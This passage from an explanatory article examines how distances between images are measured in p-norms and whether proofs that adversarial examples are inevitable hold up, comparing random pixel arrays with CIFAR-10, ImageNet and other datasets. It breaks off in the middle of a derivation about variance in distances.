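# Distances between images and whether adversarial examples are inevitable

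## Images as points in space and the claim under test

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign", to a digital image. In 2013 two research groups showed that an attacker can often make a classifier return the wrong label by changing an image's pixels very slightly, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Engineers have since proposed many defences, and attackers have broken most of them. Some researchers have therefore asked whether any classifier could be safe, and several have published proofs that none can be under certain conditions. The proofs treat images as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. How strong a conclusion they support depends on how far an attacker has to move an image to change its label, and on how far apart images usually are.

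### From pixels to points

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Listed in order, these numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point. A 2 × 2 greyscale image has four pixels, so it is a point in four dimensions. For example, the image with a white top row and a black bottom row is (1, 1, 0, 0). If every pixel is either pure black or pure white, there are 16 possible images, which are the corners of a four-dimensional cube. Images with grey pixels fill the rest of the cube. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, draw the corners as a network in which a line joins two images that differ in exactly one pixel.

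Larger images work the same way. An image s pixels wide and high with h colour channels (one for grey, three for red, green and blue) has N = s × s × h values. Image space, the set of all arrays of that size with every value between 0 and 1, is an N-dimensional cube. N is 784 for MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 handwritten digits, and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten categories. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, it is 150,528. In some papers in this field n is the side length s, and in others it is N, so a change "of order √n" can mean very different things in different papers.

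### Measuring distance

The usual way to measure the distance between two images is a p-norm. Take the difference between the images at each of the N values, raise the size of each difference to the power p, add up the results and take the p-th root:

distance = (|x₁ − y₁|ᵖ + … + |x_N − y_N|ᵖ)^(1/p)

For p = 0, the distance is defined separately as the number of values that differ, and for p = ∞, as the largest single difference. The four-pixel images (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4) differ by 0.3 in the second pixel and 0.4 in the third, which gives the distances below.

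| p | Meaning | Example pair | Largest possible in image space | The same for 32 × 32 colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of values that differ | 2 | N | 3,072 |
| 1 | Sum of the differences | 0.7 | N | 3,072 |
| 2 | Straight-line distance | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | √N | 55.43 |
| ∞ | Largest single difference | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

Authors define the 0-norm differently for colour images. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once if any of its three channels changes, so their maximum for a 32 × 32 image would be 1,024. Other authors count each changed channel value separately.

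An attacker's budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in a stated norm. A common choice is an ∞-norm budget of 8/255, which is eight steps on the 256-level scale that most image files use. If the attacker changes all N values by the full 8/255, the squared differences add up to N × (8/255)², and the 2-norm distance reaches its maximum of √N × 8/255. This maximum is 55.43 × 0.0314 = 1.74 for a 32 × 32 colour image and 12.2 for a 224 × 224 colour image, although no single value changes more in the larger image. Mean squared error (MSE), the squared 2-norm distance divided by N, removes this effect of size. Under this budget, it is at most 0.00098 at any resolution.

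A 2-norm budget of 1.74 permits every change to the small image that an ∞-norm budget of 8/255 permits, as well as many that the ∞-norm budget rules out. For example, it permits changing three values from 0 to 1 and leaving the other 3,069 alone.

### Distance and what people see

Researchers limit the norm of a change to make it hard to see, but p-norms are a poor guide to visibility because images that look alike can be far apart. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, point out that slightly shifting or rotating a 32 × 32 photograph leaves it looking much the same to a person but can move it by 15.83 or more in the 2-norm, about nine times the 1.74 above.

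Two images can also be close together and look different. Sharif and colleagues tested this on 399 people. In one study, the team edited handwritten digits by hand to mislead both people and a network, changing 4.5% of the pixels on average. Participants labelled 3% of the edited digits correctly, compared with 95% of the untouched ones. When an algorithm changed a similar share of the pixels to mislead only the network, participants still labelled 97% correctly. The gap was smaller in another study, where the team changed small photographs by a fixed 2-norm distance of 6. Participants labelled 89% correctly when the team had chosen changes that preserved the look of the image, and 57% when it had chosen changes that spoiled it.

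Those tests depend on the budgets that Sharif and colleagues chose. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, avoided this by asking people to increase a change until they could just notice it. On a photograph of a cat, participants needed a median of 62 steps (out of 255) to notice a change to 288 randomly scattered red values, but only 37 when the 288 values lay around the eyes. A p-norm doesn't depend on where in the picture a change falls, so every p-norm treats the two patterns as equal at equal strength, and no choice of p can fit both results. The 3-norm came closest of the measures tried. The experiment used only three photographs and kept data from only 42 people, but this failure follows from how p-norms are defined and doesn't depend on the sample.

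Even at the standard budget of 8/255, a careful viewer could see the attack on a minority of images. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that attacks at this budget scored 0.067 on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference where lower means more similar. Cropping two pixels and resizing scored 0.074, and a near-lossless re-save of the file scored 0.006. A proof that a small change in some norm always exists therefore does not establish whether anyone would notice the change.

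### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an image changed by no more than a set budget that a classifier then gets wrong. Authors differ over what "wrong" means. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions by what each one compares with the classifier's answer on the changed image:

- **Prediction change:** the answer differs from the classifier's own answer on the original image.
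- **Error region:** the answer differs from the true label of the changed image.
- **Corrupted instance:** the answer differs from the true label of the original image.

All three agree if the classifier labels the original correctly and the change is too small to alter the true label. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) argues that both conditions nearly always hold for accurate classifiers and small changes, so the choice among the three makes little difference to experiments.

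The choice of definition matters a great deal in proofs. A classifier that is always right has no error region, so under the error-region definition it has no adversarial examples. Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions it may have plenty, because some images lie so close to the true border between categories that a small change moves them across it, and the classifier's answer rightly changes. Any theorem that even a perfect classifier is vulnerable must therefore use one of these two definitions, and it counts some changes as attacks even though the new label is correct.

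The definitions can also differ in the opposite direction, with fewer changes needed to make a classifier wrong than to change its answer. Suppose the true answer for a long string of bits is "yes" exactly when ten particular bits are all 1, and a classifier has learned to answer "yes" exactly when those ten and ninety others are all 1. By the formulas of Diochnos and colleagues, an attacker starting from a random string has to flip about 50 bits on average to change the classifier's answer, but never more than 11 to make it wrong. Setting the ten relevant bits to 1 is usually enough, because the true answer becomes "yes" while the classifier still answers "no".

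### Typical, nearest, and nearest of another class

A toy problem shows how easily different distances get mixed up. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) placed points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point came from, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new points.

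The typical distance is the average distance between two points drawn independently from a stated source. For the inner sphere, it is about 1.41. The distance from a point to the nearest other point is shorter and depends on how many points are in the sample. Among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, the closest pair were 1.25 apart. The distance from any inner point to the nearest point of the other class is only 0.3, the gap between the spheres.

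An attacker cares about the class that the network assigns, which may not be the true one. Gilmer and colleagues searched along the inner sphere and found points that the network wrongly placed on the outer sphere, at an average distance of 0.18. How surprising this is depends on the distance used for comparison. 0.18 is small compared with the typical distance of 1.41, but it is more than half of the 0.3 gap to a point that truly belongs to the other class.

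### Two meanings of concentration

Distances between random points in many dimensions tend to be nearly equal, which is called distance concentration. Ten thousand such points make about 50 million pairs, yet even the closest pairs are nearly as far apart as an average pair. When points are scattered at random over an ordinary globe, some pairs land close together and others on opposite sides. On a sphere of radius r in hundreds of dimensions, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes, almost every pair is close to r√2 apart, which is the distance between two points whose directions from the center are at right angles.

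The proofs use a property of regions called concentration of measure, which means that almost all of a space lies close to any set that fills a fixed share of it. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the northern half and everything within 0.1 of it along the surface together cover 55% of the surface. In 1,000 dimensions they cover at least 99.6%, by a formula that *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) quotes from earlier work in geometry. If a classifier mislabels the whole northern half of this 1,000-dimensional globe, nearly every southern point is within 0.1 of a mistake.

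Points can be nearly equally far apart without having this second property. One example is a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions together with a copy of it shifted by 0.3 along an extra dimension. Two random points on the same sphere are about 1.41 apart, and two on different spheres are about 1.45 apart, so the distances are almost all alike. Yet each sphere holds half of the points, and every point on one is at least 0.3 from the other. If a classifier's boundary lies midway between the spheres, no change smaller than 0.15 can alter its output. Measuring distances between pairs of photographs therefore cannot show whether concentration of measure holds for photographs.

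Confusingly, Shafahi and colleagues also call a class of images "concentrated" when it is packed into a small part of image space. Such packing weakens their guarantee of adversarial examples, whereas concentration of measure produces that guarantee.

### The claim

The question of inevitability became prominent in 2018, after a run of failed defences. One of these, defensive distillation, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks that succeeded every time. Gilmer and colleagues offered their spheres as a geometric explanation in January 2018. The next month, *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proved a limit on robustness for images that come from a smooth generating process. In September, Shafahi and colleagues proved a limit for images spread widely enough through the cube. They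 ended by calling the question itself "ill-posed", because the limits depend on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm. Eight years later, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues still leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the design of the networks.

Dai and Gifford make the strongest version of the claim, assuming nothing about the classifier or what photographs look like. First, they argue that for any classifier, and any class that fills at most half the space of s × s images, an attacker can move most images in the class out of it by changing a number of pixels proportional to s. Second, they argue that this change is small compared with the typical distance between images, and becomes vanishingly small by comparison as images grow. They take the typical distance to be the average distance between two random arrays whose values are drawn independently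 and uniformly between 0 and 1.

Other authors judge "small" differently. Fawzi and colleagues compare the change with an image's typical distance from an all-black image. Shafahi and colleagues compare it with the diameter of the cube, √N. Their example allows a change of up to 10 in the 2-norm, which is under 3% of the diameter for a 224 × 224 colour image but 18% for a 32 × 32 one.

A random array looks like the static on an untuned television, which people don't need a classifier to label. Yet both steps of the claim rely on such arrays, and either step could fail for photographs while the other held. Photographs might lie much closer together than random arrays do, so the same change would no longer be small by comparison. Or they might be exceptions to the first step, which covers most arrays in a class but not all. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019)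 illustrates this second objection with a high-dimensional blob. Most of the blob's points lie next to its boundary, but if natural images all sit at the centre, the argument does not explain why anyone can attack them.

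## Distances between random pixel arrays, by formula

Dai and Gifford compare the size of an attacker's change with the average distance between two random pixel arrays. A short calculation gives this average without photographs or sampling.

### The difference at one position

Take a single position in the image, such as the red value of the top-left pixel. Two random arrays have values x and y there, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so (x, y) is a random point in a square with sides of 1. Let t be the size of the difference, |x − y|. The points where the difference exceeds t form two triangles in opposite corners of the square, with a combined area of (1 − t)². The two values differ by more than 0.5 a quarter of the time, for example. The rate at which this area shrinks as t grows is the probability density of t:

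density of t = 2(1 − t), for t between 0 and 1

Small differences are therefore more common than large ones. Multiplying tᵖ by this density and integrating gives its average:

average of tᵖ = ∫₀¹ tᵖ × 2(1 − t) dt = 2/(p + 1) − 2/(p + 2) = 2/((p + 1)(p + 2))

This is 1/3 for p = 1, 1/6 for p = 2 and 1/10 for p = 3. *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* (Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) derives the corresponding result for values between −1 and 1, where differences are twice as large and the average is therefore 2ᵖ times as large.

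### From one position to a whole image

The 1-norm distance is the sum of N such differences, so its average is exactly N/3. The squared 2-norm distance is the sum of their squares, so its average is exactly N/6. Dividing the latter by N gives a mean squared error of 1/6 at every resolution. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses N/6 as a reference value for 32 × 32 colour images, where it equals 512.

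The 2-norm distance itself is then close to √(N/6), or 22.63 for N = 3,072. It is very slightly less, because the average of a square root is always below the square root of the average unless the quantity never varies. For a four-pixel image the formula gives 0.82 and the true average is 0.78, but for a 32 × 32 colour image the error is only about 0.001. The same reasoning gives an approximation for any other finite p above 0:

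typical p-norm distance ≈ (2N/((p + 1)(p + 2)))^(1/p)

The ∞-norm distance is the largest single difference, so it needs a separate calculation. Each difference is below 1 − u with probability 1 − u², so all N differences are below 1 − u with probability (1 − u²)^N. For large N this is close to e^(−Nu²), and the largest difference is on average about 0.89/√N below 1. For two random 32 × 32 colour arrays, the chance that no position differs by 0.95 or more is about 1 in 2,200, so some position is nearly always close to 0 in one array and close to 1 in the other.

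The 0-norm distance between two arrays of random real numbers is always N, because two such numbers are never exactly equal. On the 256-level (8-bit) scale of most image files, two random values match once in 256 times, so on average 255/256 of the values differ. Carlini and Wagner's version of the norm counts each colour pixel only once, so two pixels match only when all three channels do, about once in 17 million times. Nearly every pair of random 32 × 32 arrays then differs at all 1,024 pixels.

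The table gives the mean distance for each norm, followed by the standard deviation, which measures how much the distance varies from pair to pair.

| p | Mean distance | 32 × 32 colour (N = 3,072) | 224 × 224 colour (N = 150,528) | Mean as share of the largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (8-bit) | 255N/256 | 3,060 ± 3.5 | 149,940 ± 24 | 99.6% |
| 1 | N/3 | 1,024 ± 13 | 50,176 ± 91 | 33% |
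| 2 | √(N/6) | 22.63 ± 0.24 | 158.4 ± 0.24 | 41% |
| 3 | (N/10)^(1/3) | 6.75 ± 0.07 | 24.69 ± 0.03 | 46% |
| ∞ | 1 − 0.89/√N | 0.984 ± 0.008 | 0.998 ± 0.001 | 98% and 99.8% |

How small an attack is relative to these distances depends heavily on the norm. Suppose an attacker changes every value by 8/255, the full budget commonly used in the ∞-norm. For a 32 × 32 colour image, this change is 3% of the typical distance in the ∞-norm, 8% in the 2-norm and 9% in the 1-norm. In the 0-norm, it is slightly more than the typical distance, because it alters all 3,072 values while two random arrays differ at only 3,060. These percentages are almost the same for a 224 × 224 image.

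### Why the distances are nearly equal

In the 2-norm row of the table, the mean grows sevenfold while the standard deviation stays at 0.24. The explanation starts with the squared distance, which is the sum of N independent squared differences t², each with variance 1/15 − (1/6)² = 7/180. Variances of independent quantities add, so the squared distance has variance 7N/180 and standard deviation 0.197√N. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the standard deviation is 10.9 and the mean is 512.

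Taking the square root turns a small change in the squared distance into a change in the distance that is smaller by a factor of twice the distance. Twice the distance is about 2√(N/6), or 0.816√N. The two factors of √N cancel:

standard deviation of the 2-norm distance ≈ 0.197√N / 0.816√N = √(7/120) ≈ 0.24

The spread is about 1.1% of the mean for 32 × 32 colour images and 0.15% for 224 × 224 colour images. Among 10,000 random 32 × 32 colour arrays, the closest pair would be about 21.3 apart and the farthest about 24.0. This is the distance concentration described earlier, and for random arrays it comes entirely from adding up many independent differences.

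In other norms, the standard deviation is proportional to N^(1/p − 1/2), so it grows with N for the 1-norm and shrinks for the 3-norm. Relative to the mean, however, it always falls as 1/√N.

### Checking the formulas by sampling

A short program can check these results. It draws two arrays of N random values, computes the norm of their difference, and repeats this for many pairs. Because the 2-norm distance varies so little, 1,000 pairs are enough to estimate its mean with a standard error of about 0.008 at any resolution.

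Hawley (2022), in *Shell Volumes and Distances in High-Dimensional Spaces*, ran a similar test. He drew 1,000 random vectors for each of eleven numbers of dimensions, from 2 to 2,048, and averaged their distances from the origin, which for an image is solid black. The average square of a random value is 1/3, so this distance should be about √(N/3), which is √2 times the distance between two random arrays. In 1,024 dimensions Hawley measured 18.465 where the formula gives 18.475, and in 2,048 dimensions he measured 26.136 where it gives 26.128. Both differences are about as large as chance would produce. In two dimensions he measured 0.75 where the formula gives 0.82, because the square-root approximation is poor when N is small.

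Storing values in 8 bits changes the averages slightly, by an amount that depends on how the program produces the levels. For images with b bits per value, Dai and Gifford use 2ᵇ equally likely levels, evenly spaced from 0 to 1 inclusive. This gives the two extremes slightly more weight than continuous values would. The average 1-norm distance rises by a factor of (2ᵇ + 1)/2ᵇ and the mean squared distance by (2ᵇ + 1)/(2ᵇ − 1). For 8-bit 32 × 32 colour arrays, the 1-norm distance rises from 1,024 to 1,028 and the 2-norm distance from 22.63 to 22.72. If the program instead draws continuous values and rounds each to the nearest level, the extremes come up half as often as the other levels, and the 2-norm distance stays at 22.63.

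Rounding has a larger effect with fewer bits. At one bit per value, every value is 0 or 1. About half the values differ between two random arrays, so the 2-norm distance is about √(N/2), or 39.2 for N = 3,072. Rounding also affects the ∞-norm distance, because it makes a difference of exactly 1 possible. At 224 × 224, about 99% of pairs of random 8-bit colour arrays have at least one value that is 0 in one array and 255 in the other.

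### Dai and Gifford's lower bound

Dai and Gifford did not use these closed forms. They proved that, for images of side s, the average distance between two random arrays is at least

k × s^(2/max(1, p))

where k depends on the number of channels, the number of bits and p, but not on s. For p = 0 and p = 1 this grows as s², in step with the number of pixels. For p = 2 it grows as s.

Their proof, taking p = 2 as the example, begins with the mean squared distance. This is N × m, where m is the average squared difference at one position, about 0.168 for 8-bit images. No squared distance can exceed N. If too many pairs had squared distances below half the mean, the remaining pairs could not bring the average back up to N × m. At least a share m/(2 − m) of pairs, about 9%, must therefore reach half the mean. Counting only those pairs, and treating all the others as if they were at distance 0,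 gives a floor for the average distance:

average distance ≥ (m/(2 − m)) × √(Nm/2)

For a 32 × 32 colour image, this floor is 1.47, about one-fifteenth of the true value, 22.72. The proof allows for 91% of pairs being identical, but the distances concentrate, so practically every pair is separated by close to the mean distance.

The looseness did not matter because they needed only the right rate of growth. They were dividing the size of an attacker's change, which is of order s^(1/max(1, p)), by the typical distance. Replacing the typical distance with something smaller can only overstate this ratio, and even the overstated ratio falls towards zero as s^(−1/max(1, p)).

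For images of a given size, though, the bound is weak. It shows only that the typical distance between random arrays is at least 1.47, which is less than 1.74, the largest 2-norm change that the 8/255 budget allows. The bound therefore doesn't rule out that such a change exceeds the typical distance, although it is actually about 8% of that distance. The argument also covers only finite p. In the ∞-norm no distance can exceed 1, so the typical distance has almost no room to grow and the ratio need not shrink.

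### Nearest neighbours in many dimensions

Database researchers studied distance concentration years before anyone connected it with adversarial examples. Their programs searched for the stored item most like a query, often by treating each item as a point described by a long list of numbers and finding the point nearest the query. In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) asked whether the nearest point is still much closer to the query than the other points are when the lists are very long.

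Their theorem concerns a fixed number of data points and a query point chosen independently of them. Each distance from the query to a data point is raised to a fixed power p and divided by the average value of that power. If the variance of this scaled distance tends to 0 as dimensions are added, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest tends to 1. This is because each scaled distance tends to 1 as the variance tends to 0. With a fixed number of points, the smallest and largest scaled distances must also tend to 1, and so must their ratio. Random arrays meet the condition, since the variance for squared distances is 7/(5N), which is below 0.0005 for a 32 × 32 colour image.

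The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so Beyer and colleagues simulated it with a million uniform random points and 1,000 queries. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions the ratio was six orders of magnitude smaller, and in twenty it was only 4. They cautioned that a nearest neighbour is still meaningful if the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one of them.

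In *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001) argued that a different norm could help restore the contrast. They measured distances from the origin to points with independent coordinates, and proved that the gap between the farthest and nearest scales as N^(1/p − 1/2). As N increases, the gap grows for the 1-norm, levels off for the 2-norm and shrinks toward zero for p = 3 and above. For uniform coordinates, they also proved that the gap divided by the nearest distance shrinks as 1/√N, multiplied by a factor of √(1/(2p + 1)). Because that factor is larger when p is smaller, they recommended "fractional" norms with p below 1. (Mathematicians call these quasi-norms, because with p below 1 a detour can be shorter than the direct route.) In a test on artificial data with six clusters in 20 dimensions, a standard clustering program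 sorted about 99% of points correctly with p = 0.3 and 89% with p = 2.

François, Wertz and Verleysen (2007), in *The concentration of fractional distances*, put limits on this advice. They replaced the farthest and nearest points of a sample with the mean and standard deviation of the whole distribution, which removes any dependence on the number of points. For independent coordinates that share one distribution, they showed that

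standard deviation / mean ≈ (1/√N) × (1/p) × (σ/μ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the p-th power of a single coordinate. Every p-norm therefore concentrates as N grows, fractional ones included. François and colleagues confirmed that smaller p gives more relative spread for uniform data, but they also found data for which the opposite holds. In a set of breast cancer measurements that Aggarwal's team had used, higher norms consistently gave better contrast than fractional ones.

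Applied to the differences between two random arrays, their formula becomes

standard deviation / mean ≈ ½ × √((5 + p)/((1 + 2p)N))

For random 32 × 32 colour images, the standard deviation of the distance is 1.1% of the mean for p = 2, 1.3% for p = 1 and 1.5% for p = 1/2. It cannot rise above 2.0%, however small p becomes, so fractional norms bring only a minor gain for random arrays. Tyukin and colleagues later proved the stronger result that the chance of a large relative deviation falls exponentially with N, at one rate that holds for every p. For a random point in a cube of 1,000 dimensions, the chance that its distance from the centre is more than 20% above the typical value is below 6 in a billion for every p above 0.

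Tyukin and colleagues also found an exception when coordinates have a positive chance of being exactly 0. For very small p, the distance then depends mainly on how many coordinates are not 0, and raising that count to the power 1/p magnifies small variations in it. The exception covers differences between random 8-bit arrays, because each coordinate has a 1 in 256 chance of being exactly 0. The effect is noticeable only for extremely small p. At p = 0.01, the standard deviation for a 32 × 32 colour image would be about 11% of the mean.

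A norm can be useful for reasons unrelated to concentration. François and colleagues took 600 photographs of 200 people's faces, turned random pixels black or white, and searched for another picture of the same person using different norms. The 1/2-norm did best. This noise produces a few very large differences, and the 1/2-norm gives them less weight than the 2-norm does. They advised choosing p to suit the noise in the data.

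### What independence contributes

The mean squared distance is N/6 for any source in which each value, taken alone, is uniform between 0 and 1. It is a sum of N averages, and averages add up whether or not the values are related. The formula for the spread also assumes that the values are independent, because otherwise the variances don't simply add up. When neighbouring values rise and fall together, their differences do too, so their fluctuations no longer cancel.

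Repeating each pixel of random 32 × 32 colour arrays in a 7 × 7 block produces 224 × 224 images. This multiplies every squared distance between the arrays by 49, and so every distance by 7. The mean distance becomes 158.4, the same as for random arrays generated at 224 × 224, but the standard deviation is 1.7 instead of 0.24. Relative to the mean, the spread is the same as for the original 32 × 32 arrays.

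At the extreme, every value in an image is the same, making the image a uniform shade of grey. Beyer and colleagues use such data, where all points lie on one diagonal line, as an example that fails their condition. The distance between two such images is √N times the difference between their shades. Its standard deviation is 71% of its mean at every resolution, so adding pixels never brings the distances closer together relative to their mean.

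The contrast between near and far points can disappear even when the coordinates are dependent. In another example, each coordinate is a fresh random number plus half of the previous coordinate, so all the coordinates are correlated. The condition still holds, and in simulations the contrast disappeared almost as fast as for independent coordinates. But points on a flat two-dimensional sheet inside a space of up to 100 dimensions kept about as much contrast as ordinary two-dimensional points. The contrast depends on how many independent ways the data can vary, which researchers call the intrinsic dimension.

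François and colleagues tested this on real data, including sound recordings and the infrared spectra of apples and meat. They shuffled each variable separately across the data set, which keeps each variable's distribution but destroys the links between variables. After shuffling, the distances were about as concentrated as those between uniform random points of the same dimension. The original distances were much more spread out, typically resembling those in a data set with a twentieth as many variables.

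## Distances between natural images, by sampling

Unlike random arrays, photographs come from a distribution that nobody can write down, so researchers have to estimate the average distance between them from a sample. For 32 × 32 colour photographs, the average distance in the 2-norm is about 19, compared with 22.6 for random arrays. This difference is modest, so the second step of Dai and Gifford's argument does not fail merely because they measured random arrays. However, distances vary far more from pair to pair among photographs than among random arrays.

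### Drawing the pairs

The main text of Dai and Gifford's 2021 paper gives no distances between photographs, but anyone with a collection of images can measure them:

1. Choose the collection and crop each image to a square.
2. Shrink every image to the same side s by averaging blocks of pixels, and scale the values to run from 0 to 1.
3. Draw two different images at random, subtract one from the other, and compute each norm of the difference.
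4. Repeat with fresh images, then report the mean and standard deviation for each norm. The standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs is the standard error of the mean.

Distances depend on the range of pixel values, which is easy to get wrong. A 2-norm distance of 19 on a 0 to 1 scale becomes 4,845 on the 0 to 255 scale of most image files. Code that prepares images for a neural network usually also subtracts each colour channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The typical 2-norm distance is then close to √(2N) for any collection of images, or 78 for 32 × 32 colour images, so it reveals almost nothing about the photographs.

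Another mistake is to treat pairs as independent when they share images. Towards Data Science's *Adversarial Examples* describes a measurement on MNIST that took 100 random images of each digit and averaged the distances between pairs. A hundred images make 4,950 pairs, but each image belongs to 99 of them, so one unusually thick digit lengthens 99 distances. If the images followed a normal distribution (a bell curve in every direction), the 4,950 pairs would estimate the mean squared distance only as precisely as 99 independent pairs. A standard error that assumed 4,950 independent pairs would then be about seven times too small. Reusing images still helps, because using each image only once would give just 50 pairs. To account for shared images, the standard error can be estimated by resampling whole images instead of pairs.

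Image collections gathered from the web often contain the same photograph twice, perhaps with a different crop or compression. A few such pairs among millions hardly change the average distance between images, but they can reduce the smallest distance almost to zero. The smallest distance then depends on how carefully someone removed duplicates.

Comparisons across resolutions depend on how the noise is made. A program can produce a random array of 32 × 32 pixels by drawing 3,072 fresh values, or by starting with a random 224 × 224 array and replacing each 7 × 7 block with its average. Averaging 49 independent values nearly always gives something close to mid-grey, so the shrunken arrays are only about 3.2 apart, one-seventh of the 22.6 between fresh ones. Shrinking reduces the distances between photographs much less, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike. Photographs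 are therefore about six times as far apart as noise if both are shrunk together, but slightly closer together than noise if new noise is drawn at each size. Dai and Gifford's comparison uses fresh noise at each size.

### A shortcut that needs no pairs

For the squared 2-norm distance, sampling is unnecessary. Let x and y be the values at one position in two images drawn independently from the same source. Then

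average of (x − y)² = 2 × average of x² − 2 × (average of x)² = 2 × variance of x

Adding this up over all N positions gives

mean squared 2-norm distance = 2 × the sum of the N pixel variances

The result holds no matter how strongly the pixels depend on one another. For random arrays, where each pixel has variance 1/12, it gives N/6.

People who train networks on CIFAR-10 publish the standard deviations of its three colour channels, which are 0.2470 for red, 0.2435 for green and 0.2616 for blue. Each channel has 1,024 pixels, so the mean squared distance is at most

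2 × 1,024 × (0.2470² + 0.2435² + 0.2616²) = 386.5

and its square root is 19.66. This is a calculation from the published deviations, not a measurement on pairs of images. It is an upper limit because those deviations cover all positions in a channel together. If the top of a photograph is usually brighter than the bottom, that adds to the channel's standard deviation, but it cancels when one photograph is subtracted from another position by position. For varied photographs the effect is probably small. For MNIST it would be large, since the corners are almost always black and the centre often isn't.

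The same calculation works for other collections of 32 × 32 colour images whose channel statistics are available. The table includes CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories, and SVHN, which consists of house numbers cropped from street photographs. The distances and errors are again calculated from the standard deviations.

| Source | Standard deviation (red, green, blue) | Root-mean-square 2-norm distance | Share of the random-array value | Mean squared error |
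|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.198, 0.201, 0.197 | at most 15.6 | 69% | 0.079 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.247, 0.244, 0.262 | at most 19.7 | 87% | 0.126 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.267, 0.256, 0.276 | at most 20.9 | 92% | 0.142 |
| Random arrays | 0.289, 0.289, 0.289 | 22.6 | 100% | 0.167 |

Whether photographs are closer together than noise images thus depends on their contrast. Pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 in CIFAR-10 and 0.29 in uniform random noise. Images of house numbers are closer together because their pixels vary less.

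The mean squared distance between images does not depend on what makes them recognisable. If a program shuffled the values at each pixel position separately across the images in CIFAR-10, as François and colleagues did with the variables in their data, the new images would look like coloured static, but their mean squared distance would be the same. Natural images occupy a tiny part of image space, but this does not mean that they must be close together by this measure, because a set can fill almost none of a space and still stretch from one side to the other.

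### Which standard deviations to trust

The shortcut requires the standard deviation of the pixels across the whole collection, but many published figures measure something else. One widely copied set for CIFAR-10 (0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.2010) averages the standard deviations of individual images, which leaves out differences in brightness between images. For example, an all-black image and an all-white image each have a standard deviation of 0, so the average is 0, yet the two are as far apart as two images can be. Using the averaged figures for CIFAR-10 would give a distance of 15.7, which is a fifth too low.

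The same problem affects ImageNet, a collection of more than a million web photographs that researchers usually crop to 224 × 224. Most code for it uses standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. *Understanding Image Normalization in CNNs* (2024) cites these as an example of settings that practitioners inherit and rarely question. In a change to torchvision, a widely used image library, the developer pmeier (2020) tried to find out where the numbers came from. Someone had calculated them on a random subset of ImageNet, but no record survives of which images were in the subset or how many. After trying to reproduce the numbers, pmeier concluded that the original code had probably resized each photograph to 256 pixels, cropped the central 224 × 224 and averaged the standard deviations of the individual images.

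With the ImageNet figures, the shortcut gives a distance of 124, which is 78% of the 158.4 for random arrays. The true distance is almost certainly larger, because the figures leave out differences in brightness between photographs. If the ImageNet figures are too low by the same factor as the averaged CIFAR-10 figures, the true distance is about 155, nearly the same as for random arrays. This estimate is a guess by analogy, and anyone with the images could replace it with a measurement in an afternoon.

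The other norms have no equally simple shortcut. If the differences between CIFAR-10 photographs at each position followed a bell curve, the average 1-norm distance would be about 870, or 85% of the 1,024 for random arrays. The 0-norm depends on how often two images have exactly equal values. This is common in handwritten digits, because most of each image is black background, and much rarer in photographs. Towards Data Science reports that the average ∞-norm distance is 1 for every combination of digits, since any two digits almost always have a spot where one is pure white and the other pure black. Attacks on MNIST commonly use an ∞-norm limit of 0.3, which is therefore 30% of the typical distance, about the same percentage as for random arrays.

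### How much the distances vary

Two photographs of clear sky are close together, and a snowfield is far from a night scene. To predict how much distances vary, one has to know how many independent ways the images can differ. A standard method rotates the axes of image space until variation along each axis is uncorrelated with variation along the others. The variances along the new axes are the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix, the table of how every pair of pixels varies together. The participation ratio turns them into an effective number of dimensions:

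participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_N)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_N²)

The participation ratio is N if all N directions vary equally and 1 if a single direction holds all the variance. In CIFAR-10 the 16 strongest directions hold 72% of the variance and the weakest 1,024 hold 0.02%, so the ratio is far below the maximum of 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues measured the ratio for single classes of photographs and found about 10 for each CIFAR-10 class (10 for cats and 11 for trucks) and about 20 for ImageNet classes.

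The link to distances takes a few lines. The difference between two independent images has variance 2λ along each direction. If it follows a normal distribution, its square has mean 2λ and variance 8λ². Adding over all directions gives a squared distance with mean 2Σλ and variance 8Σλ², and so

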